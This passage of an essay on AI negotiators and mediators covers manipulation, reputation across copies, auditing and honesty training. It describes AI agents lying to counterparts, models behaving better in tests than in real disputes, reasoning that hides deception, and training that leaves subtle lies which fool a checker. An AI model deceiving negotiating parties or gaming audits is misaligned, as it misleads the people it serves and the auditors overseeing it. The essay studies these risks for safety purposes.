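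Models also differ from one another in general capability far more than the students in most negotiation experiments do. If capability correlated at 0.8 with both negotiation skill and manipulation skill, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.64 between the two skills across models, whereas the comparable estimate for intelligence in people was about 0.07. The 0.8 is invented, and none of these studies measured both skills in the same set of models. But the two *abilities* seem likely to be much more strongly correlated in AI systems than in people.

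For someone choosing a single AI mediator, the correlation between negotiation skill and manipulation skill matters less than whether that model can deceive at all. Even the worst manipulator among this year's leading models could manipulate better than most people.

An AI system has no voice to tremble and can answer in under a second whether or not its answer is true. Showing no signs of guilt or nerves probably gives it little advantage as a liar, because listeners in the group lying game did little better than guessing even when they could see and hear the speaker. Guilt matters more because it stops some people from trying to lie. An AI system needs something else to stop it from trying, such as training or instructions.

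The human evidence on charm doesn't carry over to language models either. They were developed for text, and people high on the dark triad bargained worse in text than in person.

### Reputation across many copies

Fear of losing future business gives people a reason not to lie. An agent that keeps no memory between negotiations, and has no instructions about the future, is in the same position as Ana in her last round with Ben, when lying is worthwhile if it gains her anything at all. Vaccaro and Curhan consider the lack of carryover between negotiations an advantage for research. But it also removes one of the main restraints on lying, which is a drawback for a client who wants honesty.

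However, copies of a model may share a reputation. Suppose 100 people in Ana's position use the same model, and in each case it tells the lie that gains 5 points. If each lie has a 1% chance of discovery, Ana on her own would still gain on average. Discovery would end a relationship worth 270 points to her, so she could accept a chance of up to about 1.9%. But the chance that at least one of the 100 lies is discovered is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If one discovery made all 100 counterparts walk away, each client would lose 171 points on average to gain 5.

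Honesty can be a much better policy for a model that runs as many copies than it is for one person. This holds only if counterparts know which model they are dealing with, find out when it lies, blame the model instead of the client's prompt, and can negotiate with someone else. The resulting loss must also hurt whoever trains or instructs the model. A client who wants one good deal may not care about the developer's reputation.

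### Records and repeated tests

A human mediator's lies in private meetings are hard to discover, but a computer system can keep a complete record of its conversations with each side. In the earlier boat example, the buyer was willing to pay $60,000. If an AI mediator told the seller that the buyer would never pay more than $45,000, an auditor with both transcripts could find the lie in minutes. The auditor wouldn't have to tell either side what the other had said, so the conversations could stay confidential.

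Some systems also write out their reasoning before they reply, which can reveal plans that a person would keep to himself. In the persona study, one agent with desperate instructions wrote that a high opening price would let it "appear to make significant concessions". But this reasoning doesn't reliably reveal deception, because a model can send a deceptive message without first describing the deception.

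Auditors can also test an AI negotiator more times than any human would tolerate. Elfenbein and colleagues needed twins to repeat a negotiation, but a model can start the same one afresh any number of times. If auditors run 3,000 test negotiations with known facts and find no lies, the true rate of lying is probably below 0.1% (the usual rule is 3 divided by the number of tests). That would still allow up to 1,000 lies in a million real negotiations.

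These advantages depend on who controls the system. A company can edit its records, or test one version and sell another, and hostile governments may not agree on an auditor. A model might also behave better in a test than in a real dispute if it can tell them apart. Transcripts show false statements much more clearly than misleading true ones, so the seller who said the car "started perfectly last week" would pass a simple fact check.

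### What stays the same when the prompt changes

Human negotiators behave much the same way from one partner to the next, so people can learn whom to trust, but an AI system's conduct depends heavily on its prompt. The same models won 65% of rounds when prompted to be competitive sellers and 16% when prompted to be cooperative ones. Vaccaro and Curhan expect an agent to keep to an assigned persona more consistently than a person could. An AI mediator that was patient and fair last month may have new instructions today, and its manner may not reveal the change.

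The differences Liang and Xu found between companies' models remained when the agents could exchange only numbers and when the researchers removed the cost of delay. AI systems therefore have some tendencies from training and others from the prompt, and the prompt can matter more. The parties to a mediation would need to know about both, including whether one party wrote the prompt.

### Cooperative skill and coercion

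If skill at negotiation is strongly linked to skill at manipulation, that is a problem for anyone building AI systems to help people cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020), which sets out a research programme for building such systems, warns that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones, and that learning the first can be hard to separate from learning the second.

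"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" lists four things cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. An agent can use its understanding of others to find a good trade or to exploit their fears. Groups with good institutions can use them to exclude outsiders.

Commitment is perhaps the clearest case. Ana and Ben get 50 points each with no trade and 80 each with the best trade. Suppose Ana's AI agent can bind itself to a promise that Ben can verify. It could promise to carry out the 80–80 deal, which might persuade Ben to sign. But it could also bind itself to reject any deal that gives Ana less than 87. The best Ben can then get is 52, which is still more than 50, so he should accept, and the pair's total falls from 160 to 139.

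Nobody has deceived Ben here, so this is coercion and not manipulation in the sense used so far, and better lie detection would not help him. The promise and the threat rely on the same ability, and making the agent more trustworthy also makes its threats more believable.

One response is to work on what AI systems tend to do as well as what they can do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests creating agents with cooperative dispositions, such as a tendency to help strangers, return favours and care whether others achieve their goals. It also recommends that researchers limit how much this work improves general AI capabilities. An agent with that disposition could make the threat to Ben but wouldn't. The plan works only if such a disposition can be trained and survives training for bargaining success.

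### When training for success makes models less honest

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers reward a model for winning an audience. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another model, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winning messages. The table shows one version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

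A separate model then checked new messages against the facts. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
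| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models were instructed to be truthful, and nobody rewarded them for lying. But the audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them, so a false claim that sounded good was as useful as a true one. A human negotiator faces the same incentive when the chance of discovery is close to zero.

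El and Zou report large relative increases, such as 189% more disinformation for Qwen on social media, but most of the absolute changes are small. If each percentage comes from one message for each of the 1,024 test items, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The four increases in sales and elections together raise the count from about 143 to 179, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Only Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is clearly too large to be chance.

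Llama's false posts on social media became *less* common, although its posts became more popular. After training, around 5% of each model's posts were false; Qwen had started below that rate and Llama above it. Training may have pulled both models towards the amount of invention that this audience rewarded. If so, the effect of rewarding success depends on how honest the model was to begin with, but two models are too few to tell.

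Negotiating also involves more than writing a sales pitch, which ends when the customer chooses. A negotiator has to answer questions and may deal with the same customer again. Training an AI on repeated negotiations with counterparts who check its claims might reward honesty, for the same reasons that repeated dealing can reward it in people.

In a different experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of unsafe examples. According to El and Zou's summary, the models began to behave harmfully or deceptively in areas the training hadn't covered, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If this also happens with bargaining, a company that trains its purchasing agent to bluff suppliers might find that the agent also misleads the company's own managers.

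People who are willing to lie in business may also be willing to lie at home because both tendencies come from the same character. Training seems able to create a similar link in a model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow training. The changes on the training examples overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions, as one would expect if the training had altered something general. But the resulting misbehaviour was uneven across questions, so the link is far from complete. The model's internal activity before training could partly predict where the misbehaviour would appear, so developers might be able to anticipate some of it.

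### Whether honesty can be trained separately

Some exceptions in these same experiments suggest that a model can succeed without being dishonest. Llama became more popular on social media while posting fewer falsehoods. Competitive agents won as often as cunning ones, so a developer who trains a model to push hard and tell the truth may lose very little, at least when the model is haggling over price. The tournament's winner claimed more value than 93% of agents and left its counterparts among the most satisfied. The models in the persuasion experiments also differed greatly in accuracy, so persuasive skill doesn't determine how honest a model is.

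This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments made honesty a training goal and measured the effect on performance. El and Zou mention a relevant attempt by Kaczér and colleagues, who reduced emergent misalignment by penalising models for drifting away from their original behaviour, but this also made the models perform worse. A penalty aimed only at false statements, rather than at all change, might harm performance less.

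Bargaining exercises are a good place to try this, because the researchers write the instructions and know the truth. If Ana's agent tells Ben that she wants the equipment as much as the clients, a checker can compare the claim with her point values. Suppose the lie gains 5 points and the checker catches 60% of such lies. A penalty of more than 8.3 points per caught lie (5/0.6) then makes lying lose points on average.

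The calculation assumes that all lies are equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead that out of 100 lies, the checker catches the 60 blunt ones and misses the 40 subtle ones. The penalty then eliminates the blunt lies and leaves the subtle ones as profitable as before. The model would look honest to the checker, just as the best deceivers looked honest to opposing lawyers, and it might get more practice at subtle lying than it would have without the penalty. To avoid this, developers would need to test the trained model with a better checker than the one they used in training.

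Even successful honesty training may leave the ability to deceive in place. An honest model still has to recognise lies to be useful as a mediator, and someone who knows how a bluff works can usually produce one. The training would change whether the model bluffs under its normal instructions, but a hostile prompt or further training could reverse that change. Parties who rely on an AI mediator would therefore need some assurance about who can alter it after it has been tested.
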